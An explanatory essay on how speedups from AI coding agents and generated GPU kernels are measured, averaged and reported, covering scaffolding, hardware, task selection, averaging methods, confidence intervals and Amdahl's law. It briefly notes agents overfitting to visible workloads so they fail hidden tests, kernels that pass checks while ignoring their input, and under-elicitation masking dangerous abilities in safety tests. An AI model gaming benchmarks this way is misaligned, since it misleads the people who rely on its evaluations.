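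The original KernelBench team spent less than $1 per problem and used little scaffolding. On METR's revised set of tasks, the team's best kernels gave an average speedup of 1.05×. METR then built a scaffold called KernelAgent, which ran eight attempts in parallel and started each new one from the original code or an earlier attempt, chosen according to its speedup. With KernelAgent, three of the original models together reached 1.81×, as did the newer o3-mini alone. All the models together reached 2.01×.

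METR credited the improvement mainly to the scaffold and better prompts. It described 1.81× as "15 times higher" than 1.05×, which compares a gain of about 81% with one of about 5%. The running times differed by a factor of 1.7.

Most models made 300 attempts per problem. Later attempts built on earlier ones, so the attempts were not independent, and part of the improvement came from a search that refined its own programs. Speedups were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts, so even METR's figures probably understated what the models could do. METR gave the competing compilers a similar advantage by trying many of their settings and keeping the best.

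METR also reported that KernelAgent used up to $35 per problem, including the cost of running the kernels. It estimated that optimizing a program with o3-mini paid for itself if the program would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on an H100 GPU. This estimate is more useful than the speedup alone because it shows when 300 attempts are worthwhile.

Too little elicitation is especially risky in a safety test, because a low score may be taken as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic interpreted Opus 4.6's increase from 190× to 427× as a sign that its tools, rather than fundamental limits, had held the model back. An outside tester's research evaluations of Mythos Preview were severely limited by time, so Anthropic presents the results as a lower bound.

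Adding to an agent's setup doesn't always help, though. Budanaz and colleagues made 48 comparisons, each changing one part of an agent's setup. Agents with one submission and no practice scores wrote programs that ran about 0.88 times as fast as those written by agents with unlimited scores and submissions, but the restricted agents' token costs were lower by a factor of 1.69. A package of advice about the programming language made almost no difference, with a speed ratio of 1.05. Presenting the same task as a software repository with a reported issue reduced the speed of one model's programs to 0.78 times the usual.

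Trying many setups also lets a team choose which ones to report. If none of 48 changes had an effect, testing each one at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences by chance. Budanaz and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of comparisons, and six changes in speed remained significant. A team that tries several scaffolds should say how many it tried and retest the best one on tasks that weren't used to select it.

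### Input size and hardware

A program can be slower than the baseline on small inputs and faster on large ones. Suppose a parallel program takes 1 millisecond to start its threads and then works ten times as fast as the baseline. On an input that takes the baseline 1 millisecond, the parallel program takes 1.1 milliseconds, a speedup of 0.91×. On an input that takes the baseline 1 second, the parallel program takes 101 milliseconds, a speedup of 9.9×. A report should therefore give speedups for several input sizes or explain why one size matters most.

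An agent may also tune its program to the example workload it receives. *PerfAgent* (2026) presents an agent guided by measurements of where a program spends its time, and names three GSO tasks where the agent did this. Its changes did well on the workload it could see but less well on hidden performance tests. A standard agent without this guidance matched the human expert on the same tasks.

The choice of GPU can change the result even when the baseline runs on the same machine. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran kernels from several language-model systems on six types of Nvidia GPU and timed PyTorch again on each. On an A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on an L20. Reporting only the A100 results would therefore make the systems look much better than reporting only the L20 results.

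Wang and colleagues also compared each kernel's speedups on its best and worst GPUs. The median ratio of best to worst was 2.15, and the largest was 21.4. Current models outperform the systems tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. The differences between GPUs are still a good reason to name the GPU beside every speedup.

Results held up better when Budanaz and colleagues moved programs from an AMD machine to an Nvidia one:

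| Language | Share left out as specific to the first machine | Share of the rest still correct | Correlation of speedup rankings | Change in average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 29% | 99% | 0.96 | 1.61× |
| Fortran | 0% | 93% | 0.92 | 1.40× |
| HIP (GPU) | 25% | 95% | 0.84 | 1.16× |
| Triton (GPU) | 4% | 98% | 0.95 | 1.09× |

The programs ranked similarly by speedup on both machines, but the size of the speedups was less stable. Speedups for C programs were 1.61 times as large on the second machine, because the programs made better use of its 72 processor cores than the baseline did. The 99% figure for C excludes programs that used instructions specific to the first machine. With those included, about 70% of the C programs ran correctly on the second.

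The two studies are consistent with each other. In KernelBenchX, the median speedup of correct kernels across all machines was almost exactly 1×, so a small change in relative speed could turn a success into a failure. Many of the programs in HPCAgent-Bench were several times as fast as their baselines, so their relative speed could change more without having that effect.

### Which tasks count

Leaving out unsuccessful tasks raises the average speedup. If the earlier bell curve, with a median of 1× and a standard deviation of 0.5, described tasks instead of attempts, half the tasks would show a slowdown. Dropping them would raise the geometric mean, a kind of average suited to ratios, from 1× to 1.49×. Counting each slowdown as 1× would raise it to 1.22×. METR used the second method, which makes sense if a user would keep the original code whenever the agent fails to improve it. But the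 resulting average can never fall below 1×, so it can't show that an agent does harm.

The set of counted tasks can also change without anyone choosing to change it. Wang and colleagues followed one system through several rounds of repairs. Its share of correct kernels rose from 18% to 31%, but the average speedup of the correct kernels fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. They attribute the fall to the newly repaired kernels, which were slower than those that had been correct from the start.

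Removing a task can be justified if the reason concerns the task and not the agent's result on it. METR removed 45 of KernelBench's 250 tasks because their outputs were too close to zero, hardly changed with the inputs or were too uniform. It also repaired some tasks and added 14 harder ones from recent AI models. Zhang and colleagues excluded only three tasks from KernelBench-Verified, listed the task numbers and explained that the correct output was always zero. This rule is clear but narrow, since Budanaz and colleagues found 14 KernelBench problems on which a program that ignores its input still passes KernelBench-Verified's check.

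Some benchmarks select tasks by measuring a known improvement, and this can build luck into the task set. In its 12 reruns of each reference improvement, *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* also checked whether the tasks still met the rule by which each benchmark had originally admitted them:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in all 12 reruns | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
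|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

The 63 improvements outside the 39 GSO tasks may still be real. GSO generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on every selected test, so an improvement that reaches 1.25× on one machine and 1.15× on another fails the rule. In 91 of the 102 tasks, the improved code was faster every time.

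The problem is more serious in SWE-Perf, where most improvements were too small to distinguish from noise, even though results varied less between reruns than GSO's. Its tests come from the projects' ordinary unit tests, which may hardly use the code that became faster. The median of −0.03% is cautious, because SWE-Perf counts only the part of an improvement that its statistical test supports. Even so, an agent that matches the reference on a task with such a small improvement may have achieved nothing measurable.

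The researchers also examined selection across agents by picking the best of ten public submissions separately for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had passed every rerun. At least one submission matched or beat the reference on 384 tasks (85%). On the 39 GSO tasks among them, the ten submissions together succeeded on 30 (77%), whereas the best submission among those entered in both benchmarks scored 41% on all 102 GSO tasks. The gap is only approximate because the task sets differ. No single agent achieved the combined result. A user could get it by running all ten agents and keeping the fastest correct program for each task, but would have to pay for all ten.

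## Averaging speedups over many tasks

A benchmark with many tasks produces a speedup for each one, and most reports combine these into a single number. The choice of average can change that number enormously. Suppose an agent works on three tasks:

| Task | Baseline's time | New program's time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 ms | 100 ms | 0.9× |
| 2 | 9 ms | 10 ms | 0.9× |
| 3 | 1 ms | 0.01 ms | 100× |

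Four common averages give four very different results:

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 100) ÷ 3 | 33.9× |
| Geometric mean | cube root of (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) | 4.33× |
| Harmonic mean | 3 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/100) | 1.34× |
| Ratio of total times | 100 ÷ 110.01 | 0.91× |

Two of the three programs became slower, and someone who runs each task once now waits 10% longer. A report could still give an average speedup of 33.9× with no arithmetic error.

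### What each average measures

The ratio of total times measures how much faster the whole set finishes if each task runs once. Task 1 takes 90% of the baseline's total time, so it largely determines the ratio.

The harmonic mean is also a ratio of total times, but for a workload in which the baseline spends equal time on every task. If the baseline spends 1 second on each, the new programs need 1.11, 1.11 and 0.01 seconds for the same work, so the harmonic mean is 3 ÷ 2.23, or 1.34. A user with this workload would run task 2 ten times and task 3 ninety times for every run of task 1.

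The arithmetic mean is the overall speedup for a user whose new programs spend equal time on every task. If they spend 1 second on each, the baseline needs 0.9, 0.9 and 100 seconds, so the overall speedup is 101.8 ÷ 3, or 33.9. This user would do 10,000 runs of task 3 for every run of task 1. The workload also depends on the agent's results, because the user has to run the third program more often as it gets faster.

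The geometric mean is the factor that would give the same product as the actual speedups if it applied to all three tasks. It describes a typical factor of improvement and doesn't measure time saved. Total time would fall by a factor of 4.33 only if someone ran task 3 about 394 times for every run of the other two.

Averages over repeated trials of one task, such as Anthropic's training speedups, raise the same issue. If two trials reach 20× and 120×, their arithmetic mean is 70×. But a 100-minute job would take 5 minutes with the first trial's program and 50 seconds with the second's. The average is about 2.9 minutes, a 34× speedup. An arithmetic mean of 69.61× doesn't imply that the job typically takes 1/69.61 of its original time.

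### Swapping the programs

Suppose program A takes 1 second on one task and 2 seconds on another, while program B takes 2 seconds and 1 second. With A as the baseline, B's speedups are 0.5× and 2×, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25×. With B as the baseline, A's speedups are 2× and 0.5×, and the mean is again 1.25×, so each program appears to be 25% faster than the other. The harmonic mean is 0.8× with either baseline, so each program appears to be slower than the other. The geometric mean is 1× with either baseline.

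In general, swapping the programs turns every speedup s into 1/s. A product of reciprocals is the reciprocal of the product, so the geometric mean turns into its own reciprocal. The arithmetic mean doesn't, because the mean of s multiplied by the mean of 1/s is greater than 1 unless all the speedups are equal.

When two agents are compared by their arithmetic mean speedup, the running time of the baseline, or starting code, can change which agent ranks higher, even if the agents' programs stay the same. Suppose agent X's programs take 1 and 4 seconds on two tasks, and agent Y's take 2 and 1. If the starting code takes 10 seconds on each task, the arithmetic means are 6.25× for X and 7.5× for Y, so Y is ahead. If it takes 40 seconds on the first task instead, the means are 21.25× for X and 15× for Y, so X is ahead. By the geometric mean, Y leads by a factor of 1.41 in both cases, and by total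 time it leads by a factor of 1.67.

### The dispute over the geometric mean

Computer architects have argued since the 1980s about how to average speedups. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned that the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions when results are normalized, meaning divided by those of a reference machine. They recommended the geometric mean instead.

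Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the ultimate measure of performance is the time a computer needs for a given amount of work. The geometric mean gives the same comparison whichever machine is the reference, but in Smith's words it is "consistently wrong". He illustrated this with an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, in which program 1 makes up 60% of the workload and program 2 makes up 40%:

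| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y takes the most time on this workload, yet it has the best geometric mean. Smith recommends adding up the times first and then dividing by the reference machine's total. He acknowledges that Fleming and Wallace also recommend adding up the times in this example. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to do with numbers that are already normalized.

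The error can be large. In another of Smith's examples, one computer takes 1 second and 1,000 seconds on two programs, while a second computer takes 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, but the first computer takes 9.1 times as long to run both programs. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, points out that these computers are equally fast only on a workload that runs the first program 100 times as often as the second. With three or more computers, generally no workload matches all the geometric means.

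Later critics mostly sided with Smith. In their 2015 rules, Hoefler and Belli advise averaging the underlying measurements, such as running times, before forming a ratio. They accept the geometric mean of ratios only when those measurements are unavailable. Lieven Eeckhout's *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup* (2024) rejects the geometric mean altogether and recommends a harmonic mean with an explicit assumption about the workload.

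*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark of AI-written GPU kernels, defends the geometric mean on grounds of symmetry. It argues that a program that is twice as slow on one test and twice as fast on another should average to 1×, and that only the geometric mean gives this result. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the speedup factors, but it doesn't hold for total running time, because a user whose programs spend most of their time on the first test is worse off.

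### Choosing an average

If someone knows how often each task runs, the right choice is the ratio of total times, weighted by those frequencies. In the example, suppose task 3 runs 100 times for every run of the other two. The total falls from 199 to 111 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.79×. The new programs save time overall if task 3 runs at least 12 times as often as the others.

Many AI benchmarks have no such workload. KernelBench, for instance, sets task lengths at 1 to 15 milliseconds only to make timing reliable, so a ratio of total times would arbitrarily give a 15-millisecond task 15 times the weight of a 1-millisecond task. If every task matters equally and the question is about time, the harmonic mean is suitable because it assumes equal baseline time on each task. If the question is by what factor an agent typically changes a program's speed, the geometric mean is suitable. Its baselines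 also cancel out when comparing two agents that have solved the same tasks.

Sometimes no weighting can be justified, for instance when a collection mixes tiny operations with complete networks and nobody knows what its tasks represent. In that case, publishing the speedup of every task, or at least the distribution of speedups, is better than choosing an average because it is familiar.

The averages also differ in how much one undetected error can distort them. Suppose an agent changes nothing on 249 tasks, and a faulty kernel scores 283× on the 250th, as one did in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues. The arithmetic mean is 2.13×, the geometric mean 1.02× and the harmonic mean 1.004×. An extreme slowdown affects them in the opposite order. If the 250th task scores 0.01× instead, the arithmetic mean stays near 1×, but the harmonic mean falls to 0.72×.

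### Failed tasks

A program that returns wrong answers has no speedup, so any average needs a rule for failures. Suppose the agent also attempts a fourth task, which takes 100 milliseconds with the baseline, and fails:

| Rule | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the failure out | 33.93× | 4.33× | 1.34× | 0.91× |
| Count the failure as 1× | 25.70× | 3.00× | 1.24× | 0.95× |
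| Count the failure as 0 | 25.45× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the original program unless the new one is correct and faster | 25.75× | 3.16× | 1.33× | 1.005× |

A single speedup of 0 makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other results are. The same happens to the harmonic mean and the ratio of totals, where a speedup of 0 stands for a program that never finishes. Only the arithmetic mean can include zeros and still give a useful number.

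Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used zeros in this way. They trained a language model to write GPU kernels and tested it on 100 tasks, keeping the fastest correct kernel from 16 attempts of up to eight rounds each. A task without a correct kernel counted as 0×. Their results also allow a calculation of the averages under other rules:

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures as 0× (published) | Failures as 1× | Failures left out |
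|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10× | 1.28× | 1.34× |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78× | 1.40× | 2.05× |

Kevin is ahead under the published rule and behind under the other two. Counting failures as zero rewards a model for solving more tasks, which is a sensible aim, but the resulting 1.10× isn't a speedup any user would get, because a user whose kernel fails still has the PyTorch code. Leaving out the failures is also flawed because the 2.05× covers only 38 tasks, which may have been easier to speed up than the rest. Kevin beat PyTorch on 43% of tasks and o4-mini on 21%, which is a more informative comparison here.

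The fallback rule in the last row of the example is the one METR used for its kernels. Applying it only to failures can reward an agent for doing nothing, since an agent that fails every task would score 1×, while one that solves them all with slightly slower programs would score below 1×. The rule also needs one set of timings to choose between the old and new programs and another to compute the score. Otherwise, if the old and new programs run at the same speed and the timing noise is 5%, replacing every apparent slowdown with 1× gives a geometric mean of about 1.02×.

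Budanaz and colleagues report the share of solved tasks separately from the geometric mean speedup, and they assign no speedup value to unsolved tasks. When they compare two versions of an agent's setup, they calculate the speed ratio only on kernels that both versions solved. Readers can then see whether an agent improved by solving more tasks or by writing faster programs.

### Medians and fast_p

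The median, the middle value when the speedups are in order, is 0.9× in the three-task example. It correctly indicates that most of the programs became slower, but it would be the same whether the third speedup were 2× or 2,000×. If 51 of 100 programs have a speedup of 1× and the other 49 have a speedup of 10×, the median is 1× and doesn't reflect the 49 successes. The interquartile mean is a compromise that discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest.

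Stanford Scaling Intelligence designed a measure for KernelBench that includes both correctness and speed. Some models write a few very fast kernels, while others write many correct but slow ones, and a measure of correctness or speed alone would miss one of these differences. The measure is called fast_p:

fast_p = number of tasks with a correct program and a speedup above p ÷ number of all tasks

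With the fourth task included, the agent in the example has a fast_0 of 75%, because three of its four programs are correct. Its fast_1 and fast_50 are both 25%. Failures count against the agent without needing a made-up speedup, and one extreme result adds at most one task to the count.

A single threshold still leaves out a lot of information. A kernel with a speedup of 1.001× counts fully towards fast_1, while one at 0.999× doesn't count. If a kernel is exactly as fast as the baseline, timing noise determines whether it counts. Reporting several thresholds avoids this problem, and a curve of fast_p for all values of p shows the whole distribution. Thresholds below 1 can also be useful, because a kernel that runs at 80% of the speed of an expert's code may still be an achievement.

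### KernelGenBench

KernelGenBench shows how much these choices affect current results. Each of its 210 tasks is to write a replacement for an existing operation. Of these operations, 110 come from PyTorch, 50 from vLLM (software for running language models) and 50 from Nvidia's cuBLAS library. Each task has several test cases. Softmax, for example, has 18, one for each combination of three array shapes, three number formats and two directions of calculation.

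Zang and colleagues first take the geometric mean of the speedups on each task's test cases, and then the geometric mean of these results over all the tasks that a system solved. This prevents tasks with many test cases from dominating the average. Suppose one task has 18 cases that all run at 2× and another has two cases that both run at 0.5×. The geometric mean over all 20 cases is 1.74×, whereas the two-step mean is 1×.

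The method gives a tiny test case as much weight as a large one. If a kernel cuts a small case from 0.01 to 0.005 milliseconds but slows a large one from 1 to 2 milliseconds, the geometric mean of its speedups is 1×, although the two cases together take about twice as long as before. KernelBenchX instead computes each task's speedup from total times, so large inputs dominate, and then takes the arithmetic mean over tasks. Numbers from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even though both papers call them speedups.

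The best system on KernelGenBench depends on the measure:

| System (model) | Tasks solved | Geometric mean on solved tasks | Share of all tasks above 1× | Share of all tasks above 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 87% | 0.78× | 35% | 6% |
| AKO4all (Claude Opus 4.6) | 83% | 0.97× | 47% | 10% |
| AutoKernel (Qwen3.5-27b) | 47% | 1.02× | 28% | 2% |
| Best of up to five samples (Qwen3.5-27b) | 11% | 1.01× | 7% | 2% |

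Claude Code solved the most tasks, AutoKernel had the highest geometric mean speedup, and AKO4all beat the baseline most often. The last row is the most misleading because its 1.01× looks better than Claude Code's 0.78× but covers only 11% of the tasks.

When an average speedup includes only the tasks a system solved, failing hard tasks can raise it. Claude Code solved 47 of the 50 cuBLAS tasks but reached only 0.51× against Nvidia's tuned code. If it had failed all 47, its overall geometric mean would have risen from 0.78× to about 0.90×. Zang and colleagues warn about this effect and advise against ranking systems by these averages.

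A fair comparison of two systems' average speedups uses only the tasks that both solved. With the model GLM-5.0, Claude Code and a similar agent called OpenCode each averaged 1.23× on the vLLM tasks they had solved individually. On the 18 vLLM tasks that both had solved, Claude Code averaged 0.84× and OpenCode averaged 1.12×, which is 1.33 times as high. On the PyTorch tasks that both had solved, Claude Code was ahead.

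Even on similar sets of tasks, systems with the same average speedup can perform differently. AKO4all and the GLM-5.0 version of AutoKernel both had a geometric mean speedup of 1.00× on the PyTorch tasks. None of AutoKernel's kernels exceeded 1.5×, and all of the correct ones ran at more than 0.8×. AKO4all's results were more spread out, with speedups above 1.5× on 6% of the tasks and some correct kernels at or below 0.8×. Someone looking for an occasional large improvement would prefer AKO4all, but couldn't tell that from the average.

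### KernelBenchX

KernelBenchX has an even clearer conflict between solving tasks and scoring well on average. Wang and colleagues averaged the speedups of correct kernels only:

| System | Correct kernels | Published average speedup | Average with failures as 1× |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEAK | 30.7% | 1.15× | 1.05× |
| Claude | 22.7% | 1.26× | 1.06× |
| AutoTriton | 17.0% | 1.35× | 1.06× |
| KernelAgent | 10.8% | 1.41× | 1.04× |

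The four systems' ranking by average speedup is the exact reverse of their ranking by correctness. If failures count as 1×, their average speedups are almost the same. The published averages therefore mostly reflect which tasks each system solved.

The median speedup of all correct kernels was 1.0008×, and 46.6% of them were slower than PyTorch. Headlines of "1.15× to 1.41×" and "no typical improvement" would both be accurate, because a minority of large speedups raises the arithmetic means above the median. One kernel in the study ran at 0.076×, about 13 times slower than PyTorch, but a slowdown of that size lowers an arithmetic mean by less than a single 2× speedup raises it.

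Wang and colleagues note that their arithmetic mean and the ratio of total times can differ substantially when there are outliers. They give the average speedup of GEAK's final kernels as 1.15× in one place and 1.44× in another, with the same share of correct kernels. Different GPUs or averaging methods could explain this, but the paper doesn't give the reason. To avoid this ambiguity, a report has to state the averaging method beside each number.

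### Confidence intervals

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that someone might give an agent, and another sample would give another average. A confidence interval shows how precisely the sample determines the average. The usual method calculates an interval for the mean of the speedups' natural logarithms and converts the result back:

95% interval = geometric mean × e^(±t × standard deviation ÷ √n)

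Here n is the number of tasks, and the standard deviation is of the logarithms of the speedups. The factor t comes from a standard table and is about 2 for large samples. If 100 tasks have a geometric mean of 1.2× and a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval runs from about 1.09× to 1.32×.

For the three-task example, t is 4.3 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so the interval runs from 0.005× to about 3,700×. With an interval this wide, the geometric mean of 4.33× is almost useless for predicting how the agent would do on other tasks. The formula also assumes that the logarithms roughly follow a bell curve, and three values are too few to check that.

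Bootstrapping doesn't need that assumption. A computer draws thousands of new samples from the original tasks, allowing repeats within each sample, and calculates the average of each. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Zang and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for the ratio between OpenCode and Claude Code. With GLM-5.0, the interval was 1.07 to 1.73 on the 18 shared vLLM tasks, which favors OpenCode. Over all 114 shared tasks, it was 0.75 to 1.02, which is inconclusive.

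They drew both systems' results for a task together. This pairing is important because some tasks are easy for every agent and others are hard, and a paired comparison removes these shared differences. Separate intervals for the two agents can overlap widely even if one agent is slightly faster on nearly every task.

Two setups can differ in speed even when the interval for their ratio includes 1, so Budanaz and colleagues also test whether they can rule out a difference larger than a factor of 1.2. For their package of programming advice, the interval was 0.99 to 1.11, so any effect was small. Presenting the task as a software repository gave a ratio of 0.94 averaged over all models, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11. A slowdown of more than 20% is therefore still possible, and it would take more runs to settle the question.

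All of these intervals treat the tasks as independent, so they are too narrow when some tasks are near-duplicates. KernelGenBench counts PyTorch's ordinary absolute-value function and the version that overwrites its input as two tasks, and 14 of its 50 cuBLAS tasks are variants of matrix multiplication. An agent that finds one good method for matrix multiplication may succeed on many of those 14. Resampling whole families of related tasks in the bootstrap, instead of single tasks, would better account for this dependence.

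## From one faster component to the whole workload

A kernel usually does one step of a larger program, so the time a user saves depends on how much of the total running time that step takes. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, gives the whole program's speedup as a function of this share and the step's speedup.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes, 5 of them in one component. If an agent makes that component 50 times faster, it takes 0.1 minutes, while the rest still takes 95. The program now takes 95.1 minutes, a speedup of 1.05×. In general, if a component takes a share f of the running time and becomes s times faster, the new running time is (1 − f) + f ÷ s of the old one, so

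whole speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

As s grows, f ÷ s shrinks towards zero, so the whole speedup can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f).

| Component's share of the time | Component 2× faster | Component 50× faster | Component takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03× | 1.05× | 1.05× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.96× | 2× |
| 95% | 1.90× | 14.5× | 20× |

One trick on Bailey's list is to quote an inner kernel's speed as the speed of the entire application. This amounts to assuming that f is 100%, which in the example would raise the reported speedup from 1.05× to 50×.

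The limit also helps check claims about whole programs. To double a program's speed, an agent must change parts that took at least half of the running time. For a 4× speedup, those parts must have taken at least three quarters of it.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which introduced a coding agent built on the company's Gemini models, reports speedups for both a component and the whole workload. The agent found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller blocks. This made one kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster and shortened the training time by 1%. The baseline was strong because it was a rule that Google's experts had designed.

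The two figures imply that the kernel took about 5% of the training time. If "23% faster" means a speedup of 1.23×, the kernel's own time fell by 18.7%, so a total saving of 1% means the kernel's share of the training time was 1 ÷ 18.7, or 5.3%. If it means that the kernel's time fell by 23%, the share was 4.3%. The 1% is probably rounded, so the true share could be from 2% to 8%.

Even a kernel that took no time would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%. A 1% saving would still be worth $1 million on a training run that costs $100 million. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether it timed whole training runs or calculated the 1% from the kernel's share of training time. The evidence is clearer for another of the agent's results, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centers. Google measured the rule's effect across all its machines after deployment, and Google DeepMind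 reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its AI chips. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it reports much larger gains at other companies. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models (the design behind most language models). Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, sped up both training and inference (running the trained model) by about 4× for models of the forces between atoms. These figures describe whole workloads, so they are more informative than a kernel speedup. However, Google DeepMind doesn't describe the starting code, which may have left far more room for improvement than Gemini's.

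### How much of a workload generated kernels can reach

In the same September 2026 study that found zeros passing KernelBench's check, Agarwal and colleagues investigated how much of a real workload a language model's kernels could improve. They ran seven workloads on Nvidia A100 GPUs and timed each kernel. They counted library kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and convolution (an operation common in image models) as already optimal. They counted simpler operations, such as softmax, normalization and table lookups, as addressable, meaning a generated kernel might plausibly beat the existing one. They classed copying and rearranging data separately, as overhead.

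They then projected the saving for the whole workload:

share of time saved = addressable share × success rate × (1 − 1 ÷ median speedup)

The success rate is the share of test tasks on which a generated kernel beat the fastest PyTorch baseline. The team wrote 12 new tasks to measure it for recommender models, which choose items such as ads or videos for each user. Generated kernels beat the baseline on 5 of them (41.7%), with a median speedup of 1.552×. For DLRM, one such model, the projected saving at inference is 58.2% × 41.7% × 35.6%, or 8.63%.

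| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Projected time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based language model, 70 billion parameters, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| Qwen language model, 14 billion parameters, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| Qwen language model, 14 billion parameters, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| DLRM recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.21% |
| ResNet-50 image model, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | – |
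| ResNet-50 image model, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | – |
| DLRM recommender, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% |

The projections for the language models are probably too high, because they use the success rate and speedup from the recommender tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 achieved verified speedups on 22 of 56 single-operation tasks in KernelBench, with a median of 1.235×. With those numbers, the projected savings for the three language-model workloads fall to 0.7–1.3%, which is consistent with the "roughly 1%" in the study's abstract.

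The recommender projection is uncertain for a different reason. The formula treats the success rate as a share of running time, but one lookup kernel takes 37.4% of DLRM's inference time. The total saving is about 16% if a model beats that kernel by the median factor and about 3% if it fails. The projected 8.63% is an average of these outcomes, and nobody installed the new kernels in the full DLRM to measure the actual saving.

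The category "already optimal" is also debatable. It includes matrix multiplication and attention, yet AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication kernel by 23% and FlashAttention, a standard attention kernel, by up to 32.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, speeding up the "optimal" kernels by just 1.05× would save 4.1% of the time, several times the projected saving from all the other kernels combined. Such improvements are hard to get, though. In KernelGenBench, Claude Code's replacements for cuBLAS routines were slow.

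Agarwal and colleagues also tried several ways to get faster kernels, with little success:

- They asked a model to optimize 11 kernels that already worked. After two rounds, the overall speedup was 1.000×, and the model had returned one kernel unchanged although it was 67 times slower than the baseline.
- They tested 12 block sizes for each of 9 kernels. The overall speedup was 1.012×, and no kernel went from slower than the baseline to faster.
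- They put the exact dimensions of the data in the prompt. This fixed a defect in simple operations, but in 12 of 19 cases the model kept the same block sizes for matrix multiplication.
- They took the best of four attempts. This tripled the share of useful kernels but produced no new speedups.

These were modest efforts compared with METR's 300 attempts per problem, so they don't show that a longer search would fail.

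### Production gains at Meta

Meta's engineering post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports much larger savings than these projections. KernelEvolve is an agent that writes kernels for Meta's ad-ranking models by searching through hundreds of versions. According to Meta, it raised the inference throughput of the Andromeda ads model on Nvidia GPUs by more than 60% over a baseline that already used compiled PyTorch and vendor libraries. Meta also says it raised the training throughput of another ads model by more than 25% on the company's own MTIA chips.

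A 60% rise in throughput means that each request takes 37.5% less time on the chip, if nothing else changed. The new kernels must have replaced work that took at least 37.5% of the original time. This would be impossible in the language models above unless the agent also beat the "optimal" kernels, but it is plausible for a recommender. If Andromeda's addressable share were 58.2%, as in DLRM, those parts would have to run about 2.8 times as fast. Meta's technical paper, *KernelEvolve* (2025), reports speedups of 1.25× to 17× for individual operations, so a factor of 2.8 is feasible. The engineering post doesn't describe how Meta measured throughput or which kernels contributed most, so the 60% is difficult to check.

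In one of the paper's examples, profiling showed that a PyTorch convolution spent only 26% of its time in the library's convolution kernel and more than half converting the data to another layout and back. KernelEvolve's kernel avoids these conversions by working on the data in its original layout. It took about twice as long as the library's kernel, but the complete operation became 2.3 times as fast. The speedup was 1.62× over a well-known workaround that uses a faster library routine. Agarwal and colleagues' method would have missed this opportunity because it would have classified the convolution as optimal and the conversions as overhead.

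A speedup usually shrinks as the measurement covers more of the system. Measured on its own, a kernel that shortens users' event histories was up to 14.5 times as fast as PyTorch, but it was only 2 times as fast in Meta's end-to-end production benchmarks.

A kernel occasionally saves more time than Amdahl's law predicts, because the law assumes that the rest of the system stays the same. If an operation has no version for Meta's chips, engineers may have to run it on separate CPU servers. In one production model, the extra network traffic added 10 to 20 milliseconds, out of the 100 allowed for an answer. A kernel that runs the operation on Meta's chips can remove this delay, even if the operation itself takes almost no time.

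### From small models to large ones

Bailey's list also includes quoting "performance results projected to a full system". The equivalent for AI training is to speed up a small model on one device and assume that a large model on thousands of devices would benefit equally. That assumption can fail because each part's share of the total time changes with scale.

Fixed overhead is the simplest case. Suppose each training step of a small model takes 10 milliseconds, 9 of which go to starting kernels and other preparation. Removing the preparation gives a 10× speedup. If a large model needs the same 9 milliseconds of preparation but 991 milliseconds of calculation, the same change gives a 1.009× speedup.

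The mix of operations also changes with model size. In a transformer, doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples the work in its main matrix multiplications but only doubles the work in simpler operations such as normalization. This helps explain why the addressable operations took 16.8% of inference time in the 14-billion-parameter model and 8.9% in the 70-billion-parameter one, though the two models also differ in design. If an agent made all these operations twice as fast, it would save 8.4% of inference time on the smaller model and 4.5% on the larger.

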